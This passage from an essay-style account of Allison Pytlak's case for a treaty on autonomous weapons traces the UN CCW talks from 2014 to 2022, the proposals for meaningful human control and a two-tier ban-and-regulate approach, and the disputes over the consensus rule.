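# Allison Pytlak's case for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons

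## Who Allison Pytlak is, and how the talks on autonomous weapons began

Allison Pytlak is a specialist in disarmament and cyber policy who for several years followed United Nations arms talks for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), an international peace organisation. She has argued that states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once a person activates them, these weapons use sensor data to select targets and apply force without further human intervention. Pytlak argues that people must keep control over decisions to kill, and that binding law, agreed before the weapons spread, will secure this better than any looser measure. She made roughly this case in 2018. In 2021 and 2022 she wrote, often with colleagues, about what a treaty should contain and whether the forum in Geneva could produce one.

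Pytlak worked on campaigns against other weapons before she turned to autonomous ones. After earning a degree in international relations at the University of Toronto, she volunteered with Mines Action Canada, the Canadian member of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and then interned with the international campaign in Geneva. In *Allison Pytlak*, an interview with the website Peace Is Sexy, she traced this path to a youth forum held beside a conference on the Mine Ban Treaty, where a woman from Uganda described losing a leg to a landmine while riding a bus. By the time of the interview, Pytlak was campaign manager of Control Arms, the coalition that pressed for the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for international arms sales.

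She next moved to WILPF's disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will. She started as a programme consultant, according to the European Leadership Network's page *Allison Pytlak*, and later managed the programme. Pytlak and Ray Acheson, who led the programme, were its only staff when University of Toronto Magazine profiled them in the year of the UN negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban. They shared most projects, including work on autonomous weapons. Pytlak also sat on the governance body of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

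By 2023 Pytlak had left WILPF for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. The Stimson Center's profile *Allison Pytlak* lists her as senior fellow and director of its Cyber Program, working on accountability and deterrence in cyberspace, UN cyber diplomacy and online scam operations. She made her case for a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly while at WILPF. Her expertise is in how states negotiate, more than in robotics or the law of war.

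### How an autonomous weapon works

A person chooses an autonomous weapon, decides where and when to release it, and switches it on. The weapon then scans its surroundings with sensors such as cameras, radar or heat detectors. Software compares the sensor data with a target profile, a stored pattern, such as a heat shape or the outline of a vehicle, that represents the kind of thing the user wants to hit. When the match is close enough, the weapon applies force without anyone approving the strike. A loitering munition, for instance, circles over an area until something below fits the profile, then dives and explodes.

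The person who switched the weapon on therefore knows the profile and the area but may not know the target. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. A bus will set off the same response as an army truck if the sensor readings are similar enough.

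International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, argued that machines may never reproduce the human qualities these judgements need, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible for the unlawful killings that resulted (Wareham (2017), in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*). Supporters of the weapons reply that machines will calculate faster and more accurately than soldiers, spare soldiers' lives and not kill out of revenge. WILPF summarises and rejects these claims on Reaching Critical Will's page *Preventing the development of autonomous weapon systems*.

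The operators of a remotely piloted drone fly it from a distance, pick the target and decide when to fire, while in an autonomous weapon, software selects the target and triggers the strike. The two may look the same from the ground, and a change of software could turn one into the other. Wareham therefore treated armed drones as a step in a trend towards autonomy. On its page, Reaching Critical Will counted more than 380 partly autonomous systems in use or in development in at least 12 countries.

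### The Convention and its consensus rule

States have held most of their talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1981. The CCW is a framework treaty whose rules are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon. According to the research institute SIPRI, the original three protocols banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, regulated landmines and booby traps, and limited incendiary weapons. States later added two more, one of which bans using or transferring blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could take the form of a sixth protocol.

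The states parties meet every year and hold review conferences at longer intervals. Since 2017 they have left the detailed discussion of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains that any state party may take part, as may states outside the treaty, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. The group cannot adopt a treaty, but it writes a report with recommendations. The states parties then decide whether the group will keep meeting, for how many days and for what purpose.

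Both bodies decide by consensus, which in the CCW means that one state can block a proposal that all the others support. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019), Acheson, who wrote much of WILPF's reporting from Geneva, described this as an absolute veto for every state over every decision. Acheson also reported, in *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (2019), that Russia alone had cut the group's meeting time for 2019 to seven days.

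Acheson also objected to how the rule worked in practice. At the August 2019 session, when Russia wanted changes to every paragraph of the draft conclusions, the organisers put the text on a screen and tracked each edit. When Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on bias in algorithms had disappeared even though nobody had objected to it, they got no real answer. If Acheson's account is accurate, states did not benefit equally from their formally equal veto, because chairs tried harder to satisfy military powers than anyone else.

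### The talks from 2014 to 2020

The states parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a first, informal meeting on autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots recalled in *Our first year of campaigning* that the decision was uncertain until the chair's gavel fell, because a single objection would have blocked it. Representatives of 87 countries met in Geneva in May 2014 and heard 18 experts. Two more informal meetings followed, in 2015 and 2016, and in December 2016 the review conference set up the expert group. According to *The story so far*, a timeline by Stop Killer Robots, the group had to cancel its first session in August 2017 for lack of money and began work that November.

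In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group start negotiating a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it, to ensure meaningful human control over the selection and attack of targets. Meaningful human control requires a person to understand and limit a weapon well enough to answer for its use. Most countries wanted negotiations, Acheson wrote in *New law needed now* (2018), but the United States and Russia said they would refuse a mandate for them. The session ran past one in the morning, and the only recommendation left at the end was to keep exploring options, as Acheson reported in *Mind the downward spiral* (2018).

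Claims of majority support from this period need some care, because counting the Non-Aligned Movement's statement raises the number of supporters. According to Human Rights Watch, this bloc of about 125 states had called for a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The number of states that individually asked for a ban was much lower, at 26 in April 2018 and 29 in August 2019. Many more states backed new law of some kind than backed the prohibition that campaigners wanted.

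The group did agree on a list of guiding principles, ten of them in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019. Under the principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, and states should assess risks while designing and testing them. Under the eleventh, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with the law. The annual meeting of states parties adopted the full list in November 2019. The list creates no new obligations, and states affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 quotes in its *critical commentary* (2019).

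The report that the expert group agreed in August 2019 does not use the term "human control". France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had objected to it, France even though its own armed forces minister had earlier that year rejected machines that escape "any form of human control". Human Rights Watch nevertheless thought the eleventh principle reflected growing agreement on human control. Acheson thought that governments already paying for such weapons did not want the key concept discussed. Both readings fit the facts, since most delegations favoured human control in some form, but four objections were more than enough under the consensus rule to keep the words out.

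The same November meeting gave the group ten days in 2020 and, tentatively, ten to twenty in 2021. The group was to work towards recommendations on "aspects of the normative and operational framework". The campaign called this wording convoluted and ambiguous, as Acheson noted in *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019). The group planned to begin in June 2020 but did not meet until September. Its work for that year ended in April 2021 with a summary by the chair, because the members could not agree on a substantive report. The options in the summary closely resembled those of 2018: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no new measures. According to Digital Watch, the chair did not regard these as mutually exclusive.

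### The CCW Report and its authors

WILPF took part in these talks as a member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty. The coalition is now named Stop Killer Robots and has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page. WILPF calls itself a founding member, but it was not among the seven organisations that agreed to create the campaign in New York in October 2012. One of the seven was Mines Action Canada, where Pytlak had once volunteered. WILPF joined the steering committee soon afterwards and is one of the nine members listed in the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013).

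During the Geneva meetings, Reaching Critical Will published the *CCW Report*, a daily newsletter of news and comment for delegates and campaigners. Pytlak wrote about autonomous weapons mainly in this newsletter, but a text in it cannot be assumed to be hers. The issue of 13 November 2017, for example, named Acheson as editor, opened with Wareham's article and included one by Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada. Its front page carried a notice that the views in it were not necessarily those of WILPF or the campaign.

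Pytlak's list of publications, on the Forum on the Arms Trade's page *Allison Pytlak*, covers October 2020 to September 2023 and marks joint work with an asterisk. The five 2021 issues of the *CCW Report* on the list have the asterisk, as does the issue of 3 June 2022, but the issue of 22 November 2022 is listed as hers alone. An asterisk on an issue does not prove that Pytlak helped to write any particular article in it. The list includes the July 2021 issue and names its editorial, *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (2021), but the editorial carries only Acheson's name.

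The same caution applies to other WILPF texts. Acheson is the sole author of *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots* (2020). Sylvie Ndongmo, director of WILPF Cameroon, delivered the WILPF statement to the expert group in April 2018. Pytlak co-edited a book on armed drones, *The humanitarian impact of drones* (2017), with Acheson, Bolton and Minor, but it covers remotely piloted aircraft. She also took notes at the April 2018 session, and Wareham (2018) drew on them for the campaign's account of the meeting.

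Two editorials from that session are credited to Pytlak alone, and they are the clearest known record of her views before 2021. The first, *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* (2018), is about the dispute over definitions. A Chinese delegate had remarked that some in the room were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys, and the *CCW Report* had combined the animals into a "unizonk". Pytlak wrote that the disagreement continued, with a few states holding that autonomous weapons did not exist while others were trying to describe them. At a campaign event two days earlier, she had compared the problem to cyber diplomacy, where "cyber-attack" had more than 15 working definitions and people talked past one another, according to Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018).

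In the second editorial, *Choices* (2018), Pytlak argued for a treaty. She began with nuclear weapons and landmines, where governments and campaigners can now only repair damage and try to prevent more, whereas they still had a choice about autonomous weapons. She wrote that no state at the meeting supported a weapon that worked entirely without human control, though states differed over how much control they meant. She concluded that a prohibition was the best response. She thought the alternatives had merit but "do not go far enough", because they would be less effective, less binding and less lasting. She cited the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent within the CCW, and cyberspace as a warning, because law there had fallen so far behind technology that it might never catch up.

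The argument for acting early is persuasive up to a point, but it depended on a moment that has passed. Pytlak wrote that the genie was "not yet out of the bottle". Eight years later Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), cited growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The laser precedent is also weaker than it looks, because an inspector can recognise a blinding laser, whereas a drone and an autonomous weapon may differ only in their software. Pytlak came close to this difficulty when she observed that cyber tools and autonomous weapons both involve dual-use items, for which intent and purpose matter a great deal.

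In April 2018 Pytlak still expected the CCW talks in Geneva to produce a solution, and she urged states to use the group's next meeting to prepare a policy response by the end of the year. Her colleague Wareham had suggested five months earlier that it might be time to leave the CCW if it could not agree to negotiate a ban. In August 2019 another colleague, Acheson, wrote that serious governments could do the work elsewhere, as they had for landmines, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. Pytlak had worked on all three issues, but no known text signed by her before 2021 proposes moving the talks on autonomous weapons out of the CCW.

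## What the treaty should require: the arguments up to June 2022

By 2022 Pytlak was signing calls for restrictions as well as for the prohibition she had favoured in 2018. Russia blocked formal work at the expert group's first session of 2022, and the chair then held three rounds of online talks. Pytlak wrote up the second round for the *CCW Report* with Acheson, and the third with Laura Varella, another WILPF colleague. Both texts mostly summarise what delegations said, so a passage picked at random is likely to give the views of a participant such as Switzerland or the Red Cross rather than Pytlak's own.

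### What Pytlak signed in June 2022

In *Autonomous weapons and questions of ethics, control, and accountability*, Acheson and Pytlak (2022) wrote that states were moving towards agreement on human control and accountability, but were still divided over whether the rules should be legally binding and whether ethics should count separately from law. They concluded that support remained strong for a legally binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control, responsibility for the effects of weapons, and strong ethical standards. The United States and five allies preferred voluntary measures and called them the only practical course. Acheson and Pytlak replied that political will alone determines what is practical, and that it was "entirely practical and feasible to prohibit and restrict" autonomy in weapons.

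Acheson and Pytlak interrupted their summary at one other point, to respond to the US delegation's remark that weapons that select and engage targets already exist and that nobody calls them unethical. They objected that people had raised concerns about some existing systems, and they cited the Red Cross's distinction between systems that target missiles and those that target human beings.

Varella and Pytlak (2022), in *Building a foundation to protect humanity*, argued even less in their own voice. In their conclusion, they took up a US delegate's phrase about building a foundation "brick by brick" and asked which bricks states would use, and whether the result would protect the most militarised states or humanity. They also listed the same aims for a treaty as the report from early June, in nearly the same words. Pytlak is the only author the two reports share, so the list is probably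 as much hers as Acheson's, though it may have been WILPF's standard wording.

Neither conclusion defines meaningful human control or lists the weapons a treaty should ban. Both reports mention a ban on weapons that target people, but attribute the proposal to Stop Killer Robots. Pytlak came closest to endorsing such a ban in September 2021, in a text about an online conference hosted by Austria's foreign ministry. *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) called for urgent action to prevent "death by algorithm", a phrase that Gilles Carbonnier, vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, had used at the conference for weapons that target humans. No known text signed by Pytlak sets out the treaty's rules in detail, but Stop Killer Robots, the campaign to which WILPF belonged, had already done so.

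### The parts of meaningful human control

In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published its proposal, *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School had prepared with her students. In February 2020 Docherty followed it with questions and answers under the same title.

To control a weapon, the operator first has to know how it works, what its sensors might identify as a target, and who and what is in the area, and needs enough time to consider all this. In Docherty's view, merely switching a weapon on does not count as meaningful control.

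The operator must also be able to predict what the weapon will do. The campaign called a weapon predictable if it operates as people expect, and reliable if it does so consistently. Prediction depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon, since a target profile for army trucks that causes few mistakes in a desert may cause many beside a motorway. Prediction becomes impossible if the weapon changes its own targeting criteria after release.

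The remaining parts are limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. The campaign also suggested limiting the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike, because the assessment goes out of date as people move about. Catherine Connolly, who manages research at Stop Killer Robots, added a limit on the scale of use in her 2024 *Ethics and Armed Forces* article, *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She explained that users cannot anticipate an attack's effects without such limits. A communication link also helps if it lets the operator call off the attack when civilians arrive or soldiers surrender.

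The campaign did not think any one of these parts was enough by itself. An operator might fully understand a weapon and still not know what it will encounter during a week of operating alone. For the same reason, Docherty preferred "control" to "judgement", a word some states favoured. A commander can exercise judgement in releasing a weapon and have no power over it afterwards.

### A general obligation, prohibitions and positive obligations

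The campaign wanted the treaty to cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data, but to restrict only some of them. The treaty would cover Israel's Iron Dome and the US Phalanx gun, which shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Docherty expected them to remain legal because they work within tight limits, fire at munitions instead of people and allow a human override.

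The treaty would open with a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this rule is about conduct and isn't tied to any particular technology, it would also apply to weapons not yet invented, and to police as well as armies.

The treaty would prohibit states from developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature escape meaningful human control. In November 2019 the campaign wrote that the treaty "could" also prohibit weapons that target people. By February 2020 Docherty listed this prohibition as a firm part of the proposal, and it covered even weapons under meaningful human control. Positive obligations would govern all other weapons. States might have to train operators to understand a system, meet minimum standards of reliability, or keep the weapon within a set area and time.

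A ban alone would not cover weapons that users can control only if they are careful. Duties on users alone would let a state develop, stockpile and sell a weapon that no user could ever control. Docherty also thought that a clear ban would be easier to monitor and would stigmatize the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) cited Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions as a precedent for combining a ban with duties on users. The protocol sets a general duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, then forbids indiscriminate attacks and obliges attackers to take precautions.

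Diplomats came to call the combination of bans and regulation the two-tier approach. After the expert group's August 2021 session, Richard Moyes of Article 36 described the move towards it as a major political achievement in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis* (Moyes, 2021). He thought that people had talked past each other in earlier years. But states meant different things by the two-tier approach. France and Germany wanted to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. The Netherlands announced in June 2022 that it would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in accordance with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots also wanted a ban on targeting people.

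### One drone, released three times

An invented example shows how the campaign's rules would work. An army owns a drone whose target profile is the shape and engine heat of a military truck. The operator checks the ground on live video just before releasing the drone over 10 square kilometres for 30 minutes, and can call it back. The treaty covers this use because sensors will select the truck, but neither prohibition applies. The operator still has to meet the positive obligations, and probably does.

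Next the operator releases the same drone over 500 square kilometres for a day. Suppose that in every 100 square kilometres, one civilian lorry that resembles the profile turns up each hour. The first release would meet 0.05 such lorries on average, or about one lorry in every twenty releases. The second would meet 120 on average. The operator cannot check them all in advance, and video from the morning doesn't show what is on the roads that evening. The army may still own the drone, but using it this way breaks the positive obligations. If the manufacturer had built the drone so that nobody could limit its area or time, the first prohibition would probably apply and the state could not lawfully produce it.

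In the third release, the operator goes back to 10 square kilometres and 30 minutes but loads a target profile for the human body. The campaign's 2020 proposal forbids this however small the area and however good the supervision. Under the Dutch version, a prohibition would depend on whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully. Under the French and German version, all three releases might not be prohibited, because France calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it can change its own rules of operation.

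The example also shows some unresolved problems in the campaign's proposal. The proposal contains no figure for area or time, so an operator could not tell where between 10 and 500 square kilometres the lawful use stops. Docherty gave weapons that apply force on the basis of machine learning as an example of systems too complex for users to understand. A drone that recognises trucks on camera would very likely rely on machine learning, so a strict reading would ban even the first release. The ban on human targets would also not protect the driver of the truck.

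Supporters of that ban have a partial answer about the driver. Connolly objected to machines classifying people by weight, heat or movement, both because it reduces them to data and because the law requires difficult judgments about a person that it does not require about a truck. A soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender, and a civilian may be taking part in the fighting. This explains why a human profile is worse than a vehicle profile, but not why the driver's dignity matters less than that of someone on foot.

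### Where Pytlak stood between the two platforms

Stop Killer Robots has hardly changed its platform since 2020. Its guide for policy makers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), called for positive obligations on every system the treaty did not prohibit. Its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) called for the same two prohibitions, along with duties to understand all other systems and limit the area and duration of their use.

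WILPF supported the campaign's treaty but had further reasons for wanting it. In WILPF's guide of 2020, Acheson argued that societies often treat readiness for violence as proof of manhood, and that a weapon without empathy would carry this idea to its extreme. The guide also pointed out that armed forces already sometimes count men as militants merely because of their age and sex. If programmers wrote that assumption into a target profile, the weapon would commit gender-based violence against civilian men. Acheson raised the same worry about race, since facial recognition software struggles to recognise people of colour.

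WILPF's antimilitarism is hard to reconcile with the two-tier approach, which requires deciding which weapons are acceptable. Acheson (2022) wrote in *Intersessional meeting on autonomous weapons highlights two paths forward* that all weapons are ethically unacceptable, and warned against declaring any level of autonomy "acceptable", but still wanted states to negotiate limits. That July, in *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (2022), Acheson described some states as treating the expert group as a way to legalise and normalise the weapons. The worry is reasonable, because any treaty that regulates how armies use a weapon also implies that they may use it.

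WILPF later went much further than the coalition. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence*, called governance "insufficient" and urged states to pursue a global prohibition on the military use of AI. Such a ban would cover software that recommends targets to a human commander, and even software that summarises documents for military planners. Six months later, Stop Killer Robots, in *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025), still asked for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

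Pytlak had left WILPF by then, and she is not known to have signed any text calling for a ban on all military AI. The phrase she signed in June 2022, "prohibit and restrict", fits the coalition's design, though the complaints about heavily militarised states in both June reports are closer to WILPF's usual language. Neither conclusion includes the feminist argument or Acheson's objection to calling some weapons acceptable. On this evidence, Pytlak was closer to the coalition than Acheson was, at least on what a treaty should contain. But the June conclusions are only a few paragraphs long, and she co-wrote both.

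### Whether existing humanitarian law is enough

According to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), most states parties called for a new legally binding instrument at the expert group's autumn session that year. The minority thought humanitarian law was already sufficient. The United Kingdom took this position in June 2022, as Acheson and Pytlak reported, while the United States accepted that technology might one day require new law but was not yet persuaded. In *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons* (2024), Charlie Trumbull, a former lawyer at the US State Department, explained the minority's view. He argued that autonomy may make weapons more precise, and that a weapon that consistently told combatants from civilians would cause little concern under humanitarian law.

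Docherty replied that humanitarian law was written for humans, by people who never imagined fully autonomous weapons. The new treaty would also cover policing and the development and production of weapons. At Austria's online conference in 2021, Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross granted that the law already forbids unpredictable weapons, but thought new rules would make it clearer, as they had for blinding lasers. If the law already forbids these weapons, a treaty banning their use would mainly clarify it, and the ban on targeting people would be the larger change.

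Governments that trust existing law also rely on national reviews of new weapons, which Additional Protocol I requires. Trumbull favoured stronger reviews but admitted that very few states conduct any, and that the United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel have not joined the protocol. The United States does review its weapons as a matter of policy. Austria asked in April 2022 whether a weapon that learns would need another review once it began to behave differently. A review of the truck drone before its software changed would not have covered how it behaved afterwards.

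The dispute about precision is harder to settle. Austria told the expert group in June 2022 that autonomous weapons would bring one-size-fits-all targeting instead of more accuracy. That may have been right in 2022, but it could stop being true as software improves. The moral objection does not depend on how well the machines perform. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules for conducting hostilities better than humans do. A case for a treaty that relied only on the machines' mistakes would weaken as they improved, so Acheson and Pytlak's emphasis on human dignity in the report of 3 June 2022 matters to the argument.

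### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

Trumbull reported that the United States and a minority of other states found "meaningful human control" too vague, and misleading if it suggested physical control. Nobody physically controls an anti-vehicle mine once a soldier has laid it, for example. Docherty answered that lawyers routinely work with such terms. A commander may be criminally liable for subordinates under the commander's "effective command and control", and courts and governments have clarified such phrases over time. Trumbull agreed, noting that the law of war already requires "all feasible precautions", and added that some ambiguity might suit advanced militaries because it leaves them discretion.

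The comparison is more useful to judges than to soldiers. When the International Court of Justice decided in 1986 that US funding of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not amount to effective control over them, it was ruling on past events. An operator has to know before releasing a drone whether 50 square kilometres is too large an area. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group that only negotiation could settle how much control the law should require, but India doubted that negotiating would make definitions any easier. States could reduce the problem by writing figures, or at least a method for setting them, into the positive obligations, but neither the campaign nor Pytlak proposed any figures.

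### Whether voluntary measures are enough

In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed principles and good practices. States would develop weapons only if users could anticipate and control their effects as humanitarian law requires. They would also test the weapons and train the operators. Australia called the proposal a "realistic deliverable" for that year. The United Kingdom warned that too much regulation might stop AI from helping armies comply with the law.

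Panama asked what the good practices would be based on, since the states developing these weapons said the weapons did not yet exist. Stop Killer Robots objected that each state would interpret voluntary principles in its own way and that nobody could enforce them. Acheson doubted that heavily militarised countries would restrain themselves without legal pressure. The Philippines suggested a compromise that would put binding rules in the treaty and voluntary measures in an annex. Trumbull later proposed an annex too, but wanted the binding part to focus on weapon reviews, testing and training, which the military powers might accept.

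The disagreement is partly about which states a treaty needs. Trumbull expected that a strict treaty would have little practical effect on the military powers for the foreseeable future, although it might help build a norm against the weapons. In June 2022, the expert group's chair asked delegates whether a good norm that few states follow is better than a very bad one that all of them follow. Acheson and Pytlak's reply about political will does not resolve this, because the governments that opposed a treaty had plenty of political will and were using it to keep their options open, in a forum where any one of them could block an agreement.

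## The consensus rule and the search for another forum, 2021 to 2022

From 2020 to 2022, Russia used its veto in the CCW on small matters as well as large ones. It objected to the format of meetings, the number of meeting days, the presence of campaigners and most of the substance of the expert group's draft reports. Other governments opposed parts of the same drafts, but Russia's refusal alone was usually enough to stop a decision.

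### Online meetings and the chair's plan of 2021

During the pandemic, the expert group held its September 2020 session in hybrid form. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status", as Human Rights Watch (2021) recounted in *Areas of Alignment*. The dispute contributed to a last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting that November. States did not agree on the dates and office holders for 2021 until April, and then only in writing.

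Russia still refused any formal session that was not fully in person. The chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, therefore held informal consultations online for a few hours a day from 28 June to 2 July, as Acheson reported. Delegates could discuss each other's papers but not adopt anything. Russia's refusal delayed the work more than it reduced it. Once delegates could return to Geneva, they met for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* (2022).

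Pecsteen wanted to use those days to prepare two decisions for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December. States would record what they agreed on in a political declaration and give the expert group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the weapons. India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico wanted it to go well beyond the 2019 guiding principles. The United States also worried that "instrument" implied a treaty. Russia rejected the whole plan and asked to keep the 2019 mandate.

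Pecsteen appealed unsuccessfully for "constructive ambiguity". When the session ended on 8 December, the group had agreed on only a few paragraphs, one of which recorded that it had reached no consensus. Pecsteen issued the substantive parts as a chair's summary, which carried less weight because no other government had to endorse it.

Bruun found that many delegations blamed Russia above all. In a later survey, also titled *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, her colleague Boulanin added India and Cuba. Russia's refusal was enough to block the plan, but even if Russia had agreed, there would have been no mandate for a treaty, because the United States would still have objected to one.

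### The Sixth Review Conference

The expert group had recommended no mandate, so diplomats negotiated one behind closed doors. Most delegations wanted to start negotiating a binding instrument, but the agreed mandate was for the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". It mentioned the CCW's existing protocols as an example, which at least kept a treaty among the options. The conference adopted the mandate on 17 December 2021 and gave the group ten days in 2022, although most delegations had asked for 15 or 20.

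Few delegations defended the result. Acheson (2021) reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that Austria did not accept that something was better than nothing when the problem was so urgent. Palestine argued that postponement is not neutral, because it gives developers time to work before any rules exist. The United States answered that disappointment is not failure, and that the essence of multilateralism is recognising differences and continuing to work until everyone agrees. Acheson called the behaviour of Russia, the United States and a few others bullying.

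The US argument is unpersuasive because the two sides do not lose equally from delay. A government that wants no new law only has to wait, while one that wants a treaty has to persuade every other party. Sixteen states, among them Germany, Italy, Brazil and South Africa, came close to making this complaint in a joint statement on the last day. They wrote that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom", and only after trying everything else. Boulanin read the statement as a condemnation of Russia, although it did not name Russia.

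Article 36 (2021) had already told its allies not to judge the conference by what it decided. It thought a clear collective call for a treaty was more important, since a few militarised states could block agreement. On this view, the majority was using the CCW to find out how large it was, and could use that knowledge in another forum.

### Three meetings in 2022

The expert group next met on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion on the first day. Russia asked to postpone the session, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Two days into the five-day session, delegates were still arguing about whether and how to meet. The new chair, Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico, then made the meeting informal, which freed it from the normal rules of procedure.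 Delegates discussed the written proposals, and Russia mostly kept silent except when others mentioned Ukraine.

States submitted ten papers that year, including a draft sixth protocol from eleven countries, most of them Latin American. Boulanin concluded that the positions had moved closer and that most states could now accept the two-tier approach. Even the United States said the approach might be compatible with the voluntary measures it preferred. The remaining dispute was whether the rules should be binding, and the US delegation wanted to leave that question until states had agreed on the content.

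In July Damico tried to record this progress in the group's report. His draft described possible limits on the design and use of the weapons, the human control or judgement that humanitarian law requires, and states' responsibility for unlawful acts. Russia, Cuba and, to some extent, India criticised most of it and spent much of their speaking time on formalities.

The group adopted a report on 29 July only after deleting nearly all of this. According to *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022), the report kept only a short outline of the kinds of proposals, an affirmation of humanitarian law, a brief acknowledgement of ethical perspectives, and a line on state responsibility. The group recommended that discussion "intensify" in 2023 under the same mandate. It could not agree on how many days to meet and left that to the annual meeting in November.

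The same evening, the interpreters had to leave and the meeting moved to another room. Russia declared the meeting informal and tried to exclude non-governmental organisations. Eleven states objected, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and Damico, the chair, let the organisations stay. He could decide this over Russia's protest, but he could not do the same for the report because it needed every delegation's agreement.

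At the annual meeting, from 16 to 18 November, most states wanted the expert group to meet for 20 days in 2023. Russia wanted ten, and states settled on ten. This time the campaigners had to leave the room before states adopted the expert group's report, which Stop Killer Robots criticized in *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots* (2022). Acheson wrote in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW* (2022) that the CCW was turning into a "one-state forum".

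Campaigners blamed other governments besides Russia. In the same editorial, Acheson accused the United States and Pakistan of abusing consensus in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, which has not agreed on a programme of work since 1996. After the July session, Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) said that the CCW had failed and warned other states that they would be complicit if they did not find a way forward. The majority that wants a treaty does share some of the responsibility, because it keeps returning to a forum where it cannot get one.

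### What Pytlak signed about the forum

Acheson wrote the sharpest attacks on the consensus rule in WILPF's publications. One is "Procedural tyranny", the editorial of the November 2022 issue. SIPRI also credits the editorial to Acheson, though Pytlak lists the issue as hers alone. Acheson also signed the editorials of two 2021 issues on Pytlak's list, *Disrupting denialism* and *Constraining militarism and controlling weapons*.

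Pytlak did co-write one text that includes views on the choice of forum, her report with Acheson on Austria's online conference of September 2021. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to redouble and triple their efforts in the CCW, and Belgium called it the right forum in a video message. Phil Twyford, New Zealand's disarmament minister, wanted to give it every possible opportunity. Wanda Muñoz, a disarmament consultant from a Latin American civil society network, said that like-minded countries should start a process outside the CCW if it failed to agree on negotiations. Acheson and Pytlak did not say whom they agreed with.

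Pytlak also worked on the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Acheson, Geyer and Pytlak (2021) edited a briefing book for delegates to that year's session. Its introduction says that campaigners want to replace "watered-down outcomes" with real results, but this refers to the committee's work in general. The Forum on the Arms Trade lists her as the only author of *The Narrative Must Change*, an article of 22 September 2021 on the prospects for the same session. The article's title and subject alone don't show where she thought states should negotiate about autonomous weapons.

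During the session she contributed to the *First Committee Monitor*, WILPF's newsletter on the committee. All five 2021 issues on her list have co-authors, and Acheson signed the editorials of 16 October and 5 November. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2021* (2021), Pytlak delivered the campaigners' joint statement on cyber peace to the committee, while Ousman Noor spoke about autonomous weapons. Cyber policy was evidently Pytlak's main subject by then.

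In her known signed texts from 2021 and 2022, Pytlak does not ask states to take the talks out of the CCW. Acheson asked them to several times in a newsletter to which Pytlak regularly contributed. Pytlak probably had no strong objection to the idea, but this is an inference from where she worked.

### A stand-alone process or the General Assembly

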